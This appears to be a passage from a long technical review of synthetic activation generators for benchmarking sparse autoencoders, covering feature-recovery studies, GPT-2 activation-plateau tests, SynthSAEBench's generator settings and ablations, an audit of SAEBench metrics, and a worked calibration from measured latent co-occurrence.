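Choi and colleagues vary the tail and the number of features separately, combining Zipf exponents of 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 with four dictionary sizes. They generate a million samples for each of the 16 settings. An exponent of 0 makes all features equally common. At an exponent of 1, the plain Zipf formula would give the most common feature a rate far above 1, so the actual rates must level off for the most common features.

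Choi and colleagues measure recovery by matching latents to features one to one and averaging the cosine similarity of their directions. The SAEs recovered features less well as the tail grew longer and as the number of features rose. The number of features had a large effect even without a tail.

| Equally common features | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
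| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Random directions would score about 0.14 at the largest size, so TopK had learned almost nothing there. In the study by Korznikov and colleagues, the same architecture recovered 99.9% of equally common features, with twice as many features per dimension. The two studies differ in dimension, L0 and training, and neither isolates the cause of the different results.

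Choi and colleagues' method, ConSDL, drops the encoder. It alternates between searching for the sparse activations that best reconstruct each sample and updating the dictionary. It came close to perfect recovery in all 16 settings, so the data contained the information needed to find the features even where SAEs failed.

This doesn't yet show that sparse coding can recover features in the extreme tail. Even with an exponent of 1 and 12,288 features, the rarest feature fires about once in 2,000 samples, so it appears roughly 500 times in the training data. The rarest features in Korznikov and colleagues' design are about 150 times rarer. Both designs also draw features independently, so neither tests whether a rare feature is harder to find when it always appears with a common one.

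Choi and colleagues say it is unclear which of their settings best reflects real activations. Measured firing rates are an uncertain basis for choosing one, because they come from the same SAEs whose ability to recover features is in doubt.

### The latents' tail and the features' tail

Suppose someone measured firing rates on one of the SAEs that recovered 9% of the features in the long-tailed experiment. Of its 3,200 latents, about 290 would match a true feature. If each of these fired as often as its feature, they would account for about 12 of the 20 firings per sample. The other roughly 2,900 latents would account for the remaining eight, an average rate of about 0.3% per latent. A plot of all the rates would have a long tail, but nearly all of that tail would consist of latents that match no feature.

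The average firing rate would still match the true one however badly the SAE had done, because the SAE has the correct width and L0. A matching average is therefore no evidence that the rest of the distribution is correct.

The shortage of very rare latents in GPT-2, Gemma and Pythia could therefore mean that the language models have few features that rare, or that the SAEs failed to learn them. Song and colleagues' ten-cluster experiment and the long-tailed results of Korznikov and colleagues both make the second explanation plausible. If the SAEs did miss rare features, a generator that copied the measured curve would have too few of them among its true features, and SAEs would be tested on fewer rare features than a real model contains.

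Counts of how often latents fire can be wrong even when an SAE has learned accurate directions. In the easiest setting in *Beyond SAEs*, the ReLU SAE had a direction similarity of 0.98, but its activations had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones, and about 67 latents were active per sample instead of 60. When Choi and colleagues kept the learned directions and searched for the best activations for each sample, the correlation rose to 0.98. Anyone measuring firing rates could run the same search before counting, but it helps only when the directions are good. For the TopK SAE with 12,288 features, the correlation stayed at 0.02.

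A benchmark designer can reasonably rely more on the frequent end of the measured curve. In the Pythia dictionary, the 3,581 latents that fire on more than about one token in 830 had an average similarity of 0.89 or higher between runs. This isn't proof that the latents are features, because two runs can make the same mistake. Similarity keeps falling below that rate, so running a benchmark with several different tails would be safer than copying one measured curve.

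## Synthetic GPT-2 activations assembled from real latents

Even a generator with accurate firing rates might produce activations unlike any that a language model computes. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) checked for this without knowing the true features in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They added up latents from a real SAE in new combinations, put the results into GPT-2 Small and compared the model's response with its response to real activations. This check won't work for generators with invented feature directions, such as SynthSAEBench, because no language model uses those directions.

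### How GPT-2 responds to a push

The test comes from Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), who reasoned that features in superposition add a little noise to one another, so a model that computes with them should tolerate small disturbances spread over many features but respond to a large change in one. If so, a real activation should have a flat region around it, called an activation plateau, where small pushes hardly affect the output. A push towards another real activation should also leave the plateau after a shorter distance than a push towards a random point, because it concentrates the change in fewer features.

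Giglemiani and colleagues used 10-token prompts from a public collection of web text. They changed the activation at the last token, after the first of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. If A is the original activation and T the target, the activation at step n is

A + 0.5n · (T − A) / ‖T − A‖

with n running from 0 to 100. The longest push is 50 units, and two real activations are typically about 40 apart. At each step they measured how far the final layer's activation had moved. This distance usually grows slowly at first and then jumps, and they recorded the step where it rises most steeply.

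Pushing at an early layer makes the jump easier to see. *Activation plateaus* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 Large, plateaus become flatter and their edges sharper with every layer between the push and the measurement. Holding the feed-forward outputs fixed removed the plateaus, while fixing the attention outputs made little difference.

### Three recipes

A real activation at this layer has about 21 active latents. The strongest accounts for about 49% of the total activation strength and the second strongest for about 10%. Each recipe replaces the active latents of a real activation and gives the replacements the original strengths.

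The simplest recipe picks the replacements at random. The rate-matched recipe replaces each latent with one of the ten whose firing rates are closest to its own.

The structured recipe first replaces the strongest latent. From the 100 latents with the most similar firing rates, it picks the one whose direction has a cosine similarity closest to 0.42 with the original, because 0.42 is the average similarity between two real activations, measured from the SAE's decoder bias. It then replaces every other active latent with one that is as similar to the new strongest latent as the original was to the old one. It doesn't match the firing rates of these other latents, so it differs from the rate-matched recipe in more than geometry.

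Giglemiani and colleagues also used Gaussian targets, random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations. They ran 1,000 pushes towards each main type of target. The KS (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) distance in the table is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of jump steps for that target and the one for real targets. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

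| Target | Mean step of the jump | Standard deviation | KS distance from real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 | 10.4 | 0 |
| Structured | 43.5 | 12.8 | 0.11 |
| Rate-matched | 49.6 | 13.3 | 0.28 |
| Random latents | 51.3 | 10.3 | 0.39 |
| Gaussian point | 52.5 | 10.2 | 0.45 |

The random-latent figures come from a second run, in which the other KS distances were within 0.03 of their values in the first. With 1,000 pushes per target, two samples from the same distribution would seldom have a KS distance above 0.06, so even the structured targets differ measurably from real ones.

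Rate matching closes about a quarter of the gap in mean step between Gaussian and real targets, and the structured recipe about four fifths. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that real activations are more than a "bag of SAE latents" and that relationships between the latents matter.

### Much of the difference is distance

A jump can come later simply because the target is farther away. Giglemiani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with each step covering 1% of the distance to the target. The last column below gives an estimate of that distance, calculated by dividing the average length of the push at the jump by the average share of the distance covered.

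| Target | Mean share of the way at the jump | KS distance from real | Approximate distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 51.7% | 0 | 40 |
| Structured, without the 0.42 rule | 54.5% | 0.17 | 46 |
| Random latents | 55.3% | 0.19 | 46 |
| Structured | 55.7% | 0.22 | 39 |
| Rate-matched | 57.1% | 0.27 | 44 |
| Gaussian point | 64.9% | 0.62 | 40 |

Random latents now do slightly better than the structured recipe and clearly better than rate matching, according to the KS figures Giglemiani and colleagues report, although they write that both recipes outperform random latents in this version.

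Structured targets are an estimated distance away similar to that of real ones, while rate-matched targets are about 10% farther. This difference accounts for roughly four fifths of the gap in mean step between the two recipes in the fixed-step test. Structured targets are closer largely because the 0.42 rule puts the new strongest latent, which carries about half the total strength, fairly close to the old one. Without the rule, the structured recipe has a KS distance of 0.31 in the fixed-step test, the same as rate matching in that run.

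The distance between activations is still worth matching, because real activations resemble one another and a generator that ignores this will spread its samples too widely. But we can infer little from this resemblance about which latents belong together in a single activation. The relative-step results give almost no reason to prefer the structured recipe to random choice when selecting those latents.

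Every combination of real latents comes much closer to real activations than Gaussian points do. This may be partly because all the recipes put half the strength into one direction. A useful control would keep the 21 strengths but replace the latent directions with differences between random Gaussian activations.

### Is the jump a fair test?

Pushing along T − A also subtracts some of the original activation, A. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) avoided this by pushing along the difference between two unrelated activations. At layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, these pushes changed the model's predictions less than pushes that subtracted the original. The gap between real and Gaussian activations also nearly vanished. Heimersheim later added a note to the 2024 post expressing less confidence in its result on directions. Lee and Heimersheim used a different layer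 and averaged the change in predictions instead of locating a jump, so their result may not transfer exactly. It still weakens the first test, which relies on the gap between real and Gaussian targets.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) provides better evidence that latent directions are special. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotate an activation without changing its length and compare pushes along one direction with pushes along a mixture of two. They summarise the result with an exponent p, where 2 means that only the overall size of the push matters and a larger value means that the model responds more readily to single directions than to mixtures.

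In Gemma-2-9B, p averaged 2.28 for the 33 most active latents of a layer 2 SAE and 2.03 for random directions. The effect is small, since at p = 2.28 an even mixture of two equally sensitive latents has to go only about 4% further than either latent alone. In a toy model with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The Gemma result is therefore consistent with latents being decent but imperfect copies of features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim caution that other mechanisms could produce plateaus, and that some directions with a high p did not behave like features in preliminary experiments.

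### Synthetic activations lack the plateau

In their second test, Giglemiani and colleagues varied the starting point. They moved real, rate-matched, structured and Gaussian activations in steps towards a Gaussian point, and recorded the first step at which the final-layer activations had moved by more than 20 units. A later step means a flatter plateau.

Real activations had the flattest plateaus, and rate-matched activations had the steepest. Structured activations looked about the same as Gaussian points, which use no latents, even though the structured recipe had come closest to real targets in the fixed-step test. Heimersheim and Mendel had predicted plateaus around real activations with a few SAE latents added or removed. These recipes don't test that prediction, because they replace every latent at once.

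Differences in vector length might explain part of the result. The active latents in a real activation have an average cosine similarity of 0.29, so their contributions partly reinforce one another. Unrelated latents with the same strengths would add up to a shorter vector, and a perturbation of a given size would be larger relative to that vector. Rescaling all the starting points to the same length would show whether length matters.

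The dictionary doesn't seem to be the main problem. When Giglemiani and colleagues encoded and decoded real targets with the SAE, the jump came at step 41.5 on average, with a KS distance of only 0.02 from the original targets. The reconstructions also had plateaus. A sum of latents can therefore behave much like a real activation if it has the right latents at the right strengths.

Reconstruction error matters more with relative steps. Compared with real targets, the jump came 1.7 steps later for reconstructions and 4.0 steps later for structured targets, so imperfect reconstruction could account for up to about two fifths of the delay for structured targets.

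### What the recipes leave out

None of the recipes uses measured co-occurrence, which Giglemiani and colleagues leave to future work. The structured recipe may capture some of it indirectly, since latents that fire together tend to have similar directions, as Li and colleagues found in Gemma. But it controls only each latent's similarity to the strongest one, which covers 20 of the 210 pairs among 21 active latents. Overall, the similarities between latents in the synthetic activations don't closely match those in real activations.

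The model's response is also a poor test of whether weak latents are right. EleutherAI's *Generating text using NL to simulate activations* describes replacing an activation in Gemma 2 9B with an SAE reconstruction that used only some of its active latents. Using the strongest 20% changed the model's predictions by an amount of the same order as using all of them. A random selection had to include most of the active latents to do as well. A generator could therefore pass a test based on the model's response while getting most of its co-firing pairs wrong, as long as the few strongest latents were right.

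The setting is also narrow. After one layer, GPT-2 Small has had little opportunity to combine a token with its context, and a 10-token prompt provides little context. Co-firing that depends on topic or grammar should matter more in the middle layers, where most co-firing measurements were made.

### Later work

No later study seems to have resampled latents by their measured co-firing and tested the results on the language model. The closest is *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, which uses an Ising model to find groups of latents that jointly represent a curved shape, such as the circle formed by the days of the week. On synthetic data with known shapes, the fitted couplings grouped the latents correctly.

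The same model could also generate firing patterns. Given the state of all the other latents, the log-odds that latent a fires are

2(hₐ + Σᵦ Jₐᵦsᵦ)

A program could start from any pattern and repeatedly update one latent at a time with these odds until the patterns had the fitted firing rates and pair counts. It would still need to set the activation strengths. If several latents together mark a position on a circle, drawing their strengths independently could put the activation off the circle, even with the right latents active.

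Another approach generates activations without a dictionary. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which turn random noise into samples, on a billion activations from a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Activations from the best diffusion model had a Fréchet distance of 0.53 from real ones, compared with 1.99 for SAE reconstructions and 0.22 between two sets of real activations. These samples can't replace synthetic benchmarks, because a diffusion model provides no list of true features to compare latents with.

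The Fréchet distance also compares only means and covariances, so the Gaussian points in the GPT-2 experiments would score almost perfectly, although they lack the plateaus of real activations. Luo and colleagues therefore also tested the effect on the language model's loss. They mixed real activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with noise, restored them with a diffusion model and put them back into the Llama model. This raised its loss by 0.05, while SAE reconstructions raised it by 0.20.

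Synthetic activations are also easy to detect in newer models. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that a simple threshold on norm growth separates natural from synthetic activations almost perfectly at most of the tested layers in most models. A second classifier separated the two well in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B for every type of synthetic activation tested.

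With these tools, a researcher could test co-firing directly by building three sets of activations. The first would use latent patterns from real text, the second would use patterns sampled with the measured pair counts, and the third would use patterns that match only the firing rates. All three would need the same distribution of strengths and lengths, and similar distances between activations. If the second set behaved more like the first than the third did, that would be evidence that pair counts add realism. Any remaining difference between the first two would have to come from relationships among three or more latents, or from how their strengths vary together.

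## SynthSAEBench: how the generator works and where its settings come from

The features in SynthSAEBench are random directions, so any realism has to come from how they fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso combine a long tail of firing rates, a hierarchy, and correlations between features.

### From random numbers to an activation

The generator first gives each feature i a direction dᵢ, a random vector of length 1. Random vectors overlap slightly, so the generator runs gradient descent on the sum of their squared dot products to reduce the overlap.

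To decide which features fire in a sample, it draws a normal variable gᵢ for each feature, with mean 0 and variance 1. Feature i fires if

gᵢ > τᵢ, where τᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the intended firing rate and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A feature meant to fire on 1% of samples has a threshold of 2.33, because a normal variable exceeds 2.33 about 1% of the time. This method, a Gaussian copula, uses the thresholds to set how often each feature fires and the correlations between the normal variables to set which features fire together.

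A correlation matrix for 16,384 features has about 134 million distinct pairs. To avoid storing them all, the generator builds each variable from a few shared ones:

gᵢ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ εₖ + √δᵢ ηᵢ

For each sample, the generator draws r normal variables εₖ shared by all features, plus separate noise ηᵢ for each feature. The shared variables act like loose topics, so when ε₁ is high, every feature with a positive weight on it is more likely to fire. The weights Fᵢₖ are random, with a standard deviation s called the correlation scale. Each feature's own noise contributes variance δᵢ = 1 − Σₖ Fᵢₖ², which keeps the total variance at 1.

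The correlation between gᵢ and gⱼ is Σₖ FᵢₖFⱼₖ, which averages zero across pairs and has a standard deviation of s²√r. The standard model has r = 25 and s = 0.1, so a typical correlation is about 0.05, positive or negative. At a correlation of 0.05, two features that each fire on 0.1% of samples fire together about 1.7 times as often as chance predicts. Roughly one pair in 10,000 has a correlation above 0.2, and at the same firing rates a correlation of 0.2 makes two features fire together about 7 times as often as chance. The strongest pairs that Levinson measured in GPT-2 Large fire together about 42 times as often as chance, and in this generator only the hierarchy produces ratios that high.

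Each feature that fires then gets a strength,

cᵢ = ReLU(μᵢ + σᵢξᵢ)

where ξᵢ is another normal variable, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the feature's own mean and spread.

Next, the generator applies the hierarchy to the features that belong to trees. It works down each tree from the root, setting a child's strength to zero if its parent isn't firing. Siblings can be mutually exclusive, like "poodle" and "husky" under "dog". If several exclusive siblings would fire, the generator keeps one at random and sets the others to zero. It can also multiply the remaining child's strength by the parent's strength divided by the parent's average, so that "poodle" is stronger when "dog" is.

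The artificial activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a fixed bias vector:

a = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + b

### Correcting the firing rates

Gating a child by its parent makes the child fire less often than intended, so the generator corrects for this by dividing the child's intended rate by the parent's rate. Suppose a parent fires on 20% of samples and a child should fire on 2%. If the generator drew the child at 2% and then silenced it whenever the parent was silent, the child would fire on only 0.4%. With the correction, the generator draws the child at 10%, and after gating it fires on the intended 2%.

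Exclusivity requires a further correction because a child sometimes loses to a sibling. The generator multiplies the child's drawing rate by

1 + Σⱼ pⱼ / p_parent

where the sum runs over the child's siblings. With four such children, the factor is 1.3, and each child's drawing rate rises from 10% to 13%. Without this factor, each would fire about 14% less often than intended. With it, each fires about 7% too often, because the formula counts every active sibling as a loss, although a child wins half of its contests with a single sibling. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the correction as approximate and report that it substantially improves the match between intended and actual rates.

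A second limit, which no correction can remove, is that exclusive siblings can't together fire more often than their parent. In most trees of the standard model, the siblings' intended rates add up to more than the parent's rate. The model has 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent. That makes 128 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64) = 10,880 features, the number given in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. The roots are the 128 most common features, their children are the next 512, and so on, so the 5,504 features outside the trees are the rarest.

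The table shows the estimated effect on the tree below the 100th most common feature. The estimates assume that the intended rates follow a Zipf curve stretched to run from 0.4 to 0.0005, and they leave out the random correlations.

| Level | Intended rate of each feature | Estimated actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Children | 1.5% | 0.94% |
| Grandchildren | 0.59% | 0.23% |
| Great-grandchildren | 0.16% | 0.055% |

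The same calculation for the whole model explains its L0. The intended rates add up to about 59 active features per sample, but gating and exclusivity reduce this to about 34, the L0 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report. The estimate for the 4,096 most common features is 25, which also agrees with their figure. The features therefore don't fire at the rates given by the Zipf curve in the configuration, so anyone comparing the model with real firing rates should count the firings in its samples.

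Parents in this model also rarely fire alone. By the same estimate, about 88% of root firings come with an active child, and nearly every active child has an active child of its own. An SAE could therefore omit the parent's latent and add the parent's direction to each of its four children's latents. A real feature for dogs would presumably often fire without any feature for a breed, so this shortcut would work less well.

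### Where the settings come from

Most of the standard model's settings are choices. The table sorts them by origin.

| Setting | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the activations | Mean 28, standard deviation 5 | Measured, roughly matching layer 10 of Pythia-160m |
| Dimensions | 768 | Same as Pythia-160m |
| Overlap between directions | 0.15 | Argued from the geometry of random vectors |
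| Shape of the firing rates | Zipf law | Suggested by earlier measurements |
| Zipf exponent and limits | 0.5, from 0.4 to 0.0005 | Chosen |
| Number of features | 16,384 | Chosen, partly for speed |
| Trees | 128 roots, four children each, three levels below the root | Chosen |
| Siblings | Always exclusive | Chosen |
| Correlations | Rank 25, scale 0.1 | Chosen |
| Firing strengths | Mean from 5 for common features to 4 for rare ones | Chosen |
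| L0 | 34 | Follows from the rates and the trees |

Activation length is the only measured quantity, and matching it doesn't show that either the L0 (the number of active features) or the feature strengths are realistic. When features are nearly perpendicular, the length of their sum is about their typical strength times the square root of the number active. With 34 active features and a strength of 4.8, the length is about 28. It is also about 28 with 17 features at a strength of 6.8, or 68 at a strength of 3.4.

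The Zipf law comes from earlier work, including Ayonrinde's fit to GPT-2 dictionaries, but the exponent is only about half of those measured on real SAEs. No feature outside the trees has an intended rate below 500 firings per million samples, whereas about a sixth of the Pythia latents that Song and colleagues counted fire fewer than 54 times per million tokens. In a training run of 200 million samples, even a feature with the lowest intended rate appears about 100,000 times, so the benchmark is a weak test of whether SAEs can learn very rare features.

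The argument about overlap is better supported. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find each feature's largest absolute cosine similarity to any other feature, then average this over all features. The average is about 0.15 for the standard model, and it depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features. For random vectors in 768 dimensions, increasing the number of features from 16,384 to a million would raise this average only to about 0.18. A benchmark with 16,384 features can therefore have nearly as much overlap between closest features as a model with many more features.

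This argument makes the number of features less of a concern, but only for interference between random directions. It doesn't apply if co-firing features have similar directions, as Li and colleagues found for latents in Gemma-2-2b. Separately, the number of features affects how many an SAE must leave out.

Speed was another reason to use 16,384 features. On an Nvidia H100 processor, the generator produces about 300,000 samples per second at that size, but only 7,000 with a million features. Training one SAE on the standard model takes 15 to 20 minutes, so researchers can repeat each experiment with several random starts.

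Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list as limitations that they "do not know how to set hyperparameters" such as the correlation levels, and that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to model. They defend their settings by pointing to how SAEs behave when trained on the synthetic data.

### How different SAEs perform

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE, each with 4,096 latents. They recommend this width because they expect a real SAE to have fewer latents than its language model has features. One of the five, the Matching Pursuit SAE, has no separate encoder. It finds the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats with what is left.

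They score the directions by average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, much as Choi and colleagues do. To score the firings, they compare each latent with the feature whose direction is closest. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is active, recall is the share of the feature's firings on which the latent is active, and F1 is their harmonic mean. The table uses Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's published results for SAEs with L0s of 20 and 25.

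| SAE | F1, L0 of 25 | F1, L0 of 20 | Direction match, L0 of 25 | Direction match, L0 of 20 | Variance explained, L0 of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 78% |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 79% |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 80% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 77% |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 84% |

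Matryoshka SAEs have the best latents at an L0 of 25, and Matching Pursuit has the best reconstruction but the worst F1. When L0 falls from 25 to 20, the Matryoshka lead on F1 shrinks from 0.15 to 0.04, and BatchTopK has a slightly better direction match (0.753 against 0.746). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the weaker Matryoshka results at low L0 to dead latents.

Matching Pursuit seems to reconstruct so well because it uses accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error, without finding the features. In an experiment with fewer dimensions, and so more overlap between features, the other SAEs explained less of the variance. Matching Pursuit explained more, but its F1 and direction match fell. Reconstruction scores on a real model would make this look like an improvement.

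The features are easy to detect with labels. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, using the true firings as labels, and reached a mean F1 of 0.974. The best SAE reached about 0.88. Some gap is unsurprising because SAEs get no labels, but the gap can't be explained by features that aren't directions, since every feature in the benchmark is a direction by construction.

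That gap has since closed. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin describes telling Anthropic's Claude to improve SAEs on the benchmark and leaving it to run overnight. By morning, F1 had risen from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional human input, it reached 0.97, matching the probes. Claude achieved part of the gain by turning a dictionary-learning algorithm published in 2010 into an SAE encoder and combining it with the Matryoshka design.

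In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Matryoshka scored lowest on this benchmark with 20 active latents, as it did with 100. At 20, the average similarity between true features and their closest latents was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. One possible reason these results differ from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's is that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the part of the Matryoshka training loss that revives dead latents, a change that helped most at low L0. The two studies also score directions differently, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

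### Do the arbitrary settings matter?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the settings by changing them one at a time and retraining the SAEs. They multiplied all firing rates by the same factor, varied the strength and rank of the correlations, made firing strengths vary more, and replaced the trees with deeper ones. In most of these experiments, Matryoshka SAEs still had the best latents and Matching Pursuit the best reconstruction. The exception was that ReLU SAEs had the best directions when firing strengths varied most.

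The ablations are a fairly good answer to the objection that slightly different settings would have produced a different winner. For example, halving the firing rates would make little difference to the ranking. But the ablations cover less than they seem to.

In the correlation test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the scale s from 0 to 0.25 and saw only small effects: slightly lower F1, mixed changes in direction match, and better reconstruction for every design except Matryoshka. However, the generator shrinks all the weights in F if any δᵢ falls below 0.01. With 16,384 features and a rank of 25, this should begin at a scale of about 0.13, and every higher setting would produce essentially the same correlations. At a scale of 0.25, the standard deviation of the correlations would be about 0.08 instead of the 0.31 expected without the shrinking.

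Correlations also have little influence inside the trees. After the corrections, the generator draws each child in the example tree with a probability of about 87% when its parent fires, so a small effect from a shared variable hardly matters. Features in different trees fire together mainly because their roots do, and two roots that each fire on 5% of samples, with a correlation of 0.05, have a lift of only 1.2. These numbers fit Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's suggestion that superposition and hierarchy overshadow the correlations. The test therefore shows that weak random correlations matter little in this model, but it can't show whether the same is true of strong correlations between particular pairs.

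The hierarchy test keeps 128 roots but changes the depth to six levels and gives each parent two children instead of four. This places 16,256 of the 16,384 features in a tree. Even in the standard model, the 4,096 most common features all belong to a tree. O'Neill and colleagues found only 23% to 41% of latents in clean families, although they studied scientific abstracts and used a different definition. Neither version of the benchmark is close to a model in which most of the common features are independent.

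The number of roots may favour the Matryoshka SAE. Its nested dictionaries in these experiments have 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, so the smallest has one latent for each root. The standard tree levels end at features 128, 640 and 2,688, fairly close to the first three nested sizes. Training the same SAE on data with 50 roots, or 1,000, would show how much this match helps. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that Matryoshka SAEs also do well on real language models despite poor reconstruction, so the match is unlikely to fully explain their performance here.

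No setting gives a child feature two parents, makes a topic last from one sample to the next, or gives similar directions to features that fire together. Changing the existing settings can't show whether these omissions affect the ranking of SAEs.

In the comments on *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin suspects that many of the scores of 0.95 and 0.97 come from over-optimising for this one synthetic model, and plans a suite of models with different properties. An SAE that did well across the suite would be a better candidate for real data. The suite would still need a plausible range for each property, and measured firing rates and co-firing counts are the obvious source.

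### Using the generator to judge other benchmarks

The settings affect more than the ranking of SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin used the generator to check SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs trained on language models.

Three of the SAEBench tests have a synthetic version. Sparse probing trains a classifier to detect a concept from a few latents. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) silences the latents whose removal most damages a classifier for one concept, and compares that damage with the damage to classifiers for related concepts. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) trains a classifier on data in which two attributes always coincide, such as profession and gender, then silences the latents for the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears. The synthetic versions use true features and simple combinations of them as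 the concepts, and groups of four exclusive siblings as the related concepts in TPP.

Chanin ran these tests on 35 SAEs, the same five designs at seven L0 levels each, and computed the rank correlation between the scores and direction match. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, 0 means no relation, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

- Sparse probing with 16 latents had a correlation of 0.49 for single features and 0.87 for combinations, among features common enough for the SAE to learn.
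- TPP had a correlation of −0.03 at its usual setting, which silences ten latents.
- SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with ten latents silenced, but −0.64 with 500.

Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the first 4,096 true features, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs had higher SCR scores. Sparse probing hardly separates good SAEs from mediocre ones. Almost every trained SAE detected single features with an accuracy above 99%, although their direction match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

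The audit advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP. The evidence comes partly from the generator and partly from SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b. On those SAEs, both scores fell during training when the test silenced 500 latents, as if training had made the SAEs worse. TPP also varied with the random seed. When Chanin repeated its usual version on the same SAE, the standard deviation was 39% of the mean score.

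The case for sparse probing depends more on the synthetic data, and it is partly circular. Part of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's evidence that their generator is realistic is that it reproduces patterns seen on SAEBench, including the high scores of Matryoshka SAEs. If the SAEBench scores are unreliable, that agreement is weaker evidence for the generator. The agreement on probing is least affected, because sparse probing also did well in the tests on Gemma-2-2b.

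Chanin repeated the tests on three altered versions of the generator to see whether the results depend on its settings. The table shows the rank correlations with direction match. The first two rows cover only trained SAEs. The last row is a control that uses features too rare to expect the SAE to learn them, and it also includes the perfect SAE and three deliberately damaged ones.

| | Standard model | More varied strengths | Rates halved | Rates × 1.5 |
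|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trained SAEs | 35 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Sparse probing, control features | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.73 |

The correlations change as much for sparse probing (from 0.00 to 1.00) as for SCR (from 0.90 to −0.10), although Chanin treats the change in SCR as evidence against that test. The audit attributes the 0.00 to an unusual relation between L0 and direction match in that version of the data. That may be right, but a similar accident could explain the −0.10. With only five SAEs, a random ranking would reach a correlation of at least 0.90 about once in 24 tries. Including the perfect and damaged SAEs separates the two tests better, with correlations from 0.58 to 1.00 for sparse probing and from 0.13 to 0.64 for SCR, but these extra SAEs are much easier to tell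 apart than trained ones.

The control row shows most directly how a chosen setting can determine a conclusion. A good test should reflect the features an SAE has learned, so its score on the control features should correlate only weakly with direction match. Sparse probing passes this check in the standard model but fails when all features fire 1.5 times as often, which raises the correlation to 0.73. Chanin's explanation is that more frequent features become detectable through latents for other features that fire with them, so the pass depends on the standard model's firing rates. Those rates are among the settings that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose without measuring them on a language model.

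## Turning measured counts into generator settings: a worked calibration

Nobody seems to have published a generator fitted to measured SAE co-occurrence. Giglemiani and colleagues matched firing rates and the similarities between latents, but not pair counts. Prieto and colleagues use real co-occurrence, but between words rather than latents. Earlier toy data uses random correlations. For example, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) gives 512 features a random covariance matrix, in which a typical correlation is about ±0.04.

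The simplest way to use the counts is plug-in calibration, which treats every latent as a feature and sets the generator's true rates and correlations equal to the measured ones. The statistical tools for this are long established. This section applies them to two latents as an illustration, not a published result. Latent A fires on 10,000 tokens per million, latent B on 2,000, and both together on 1,500. The example assumes these counts are accurate, although a flawed dictionary will bias them.

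### Firing rates

Firing rates convert directly into thresholds on the latents' normal variables. A fires on 1% of tokens, which gives a threshold of 2.33, and B fires on 0.2%, which gives 2.88. A rate based on 100 firings has a sampling error of about 10%, or more if the firings come in bunches. Latents that never fired can be left out.

If the generator has more features than the dictionary has latents, the designer has to choose how to set the features' firing rates, because the measured counts don't determine them. Li and colleagues used a dictionary of about 16,000 latents with an L0 of 41. A generator with twice as many features could use each measured rate twice, which would double L0 to 82. Halving the rates as well would keep L0 at 41, but each feature would fire half as often as the latent its rate came from.

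The existing software would accept the results as inputs. Decode Research's *Synthetic data*, a guide to the library that contains SynthSAEBench, shows how to supply a list of firing rates, a correlation matrix and a set of parent-child trees. Because gating and exclusivity change the rates, the designer should adjust the inputs until the output matches the measurements.

### From a joint count to a correlation

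The next step is to find the correlation r between the two normal variables that makes both exceed their thresholds on 0.15% of samples. The probability of a joint firing is

∫ φ(y) Φ((ry − 2.33) / √(1 − r²)) dy, for y from 2.88 upwards

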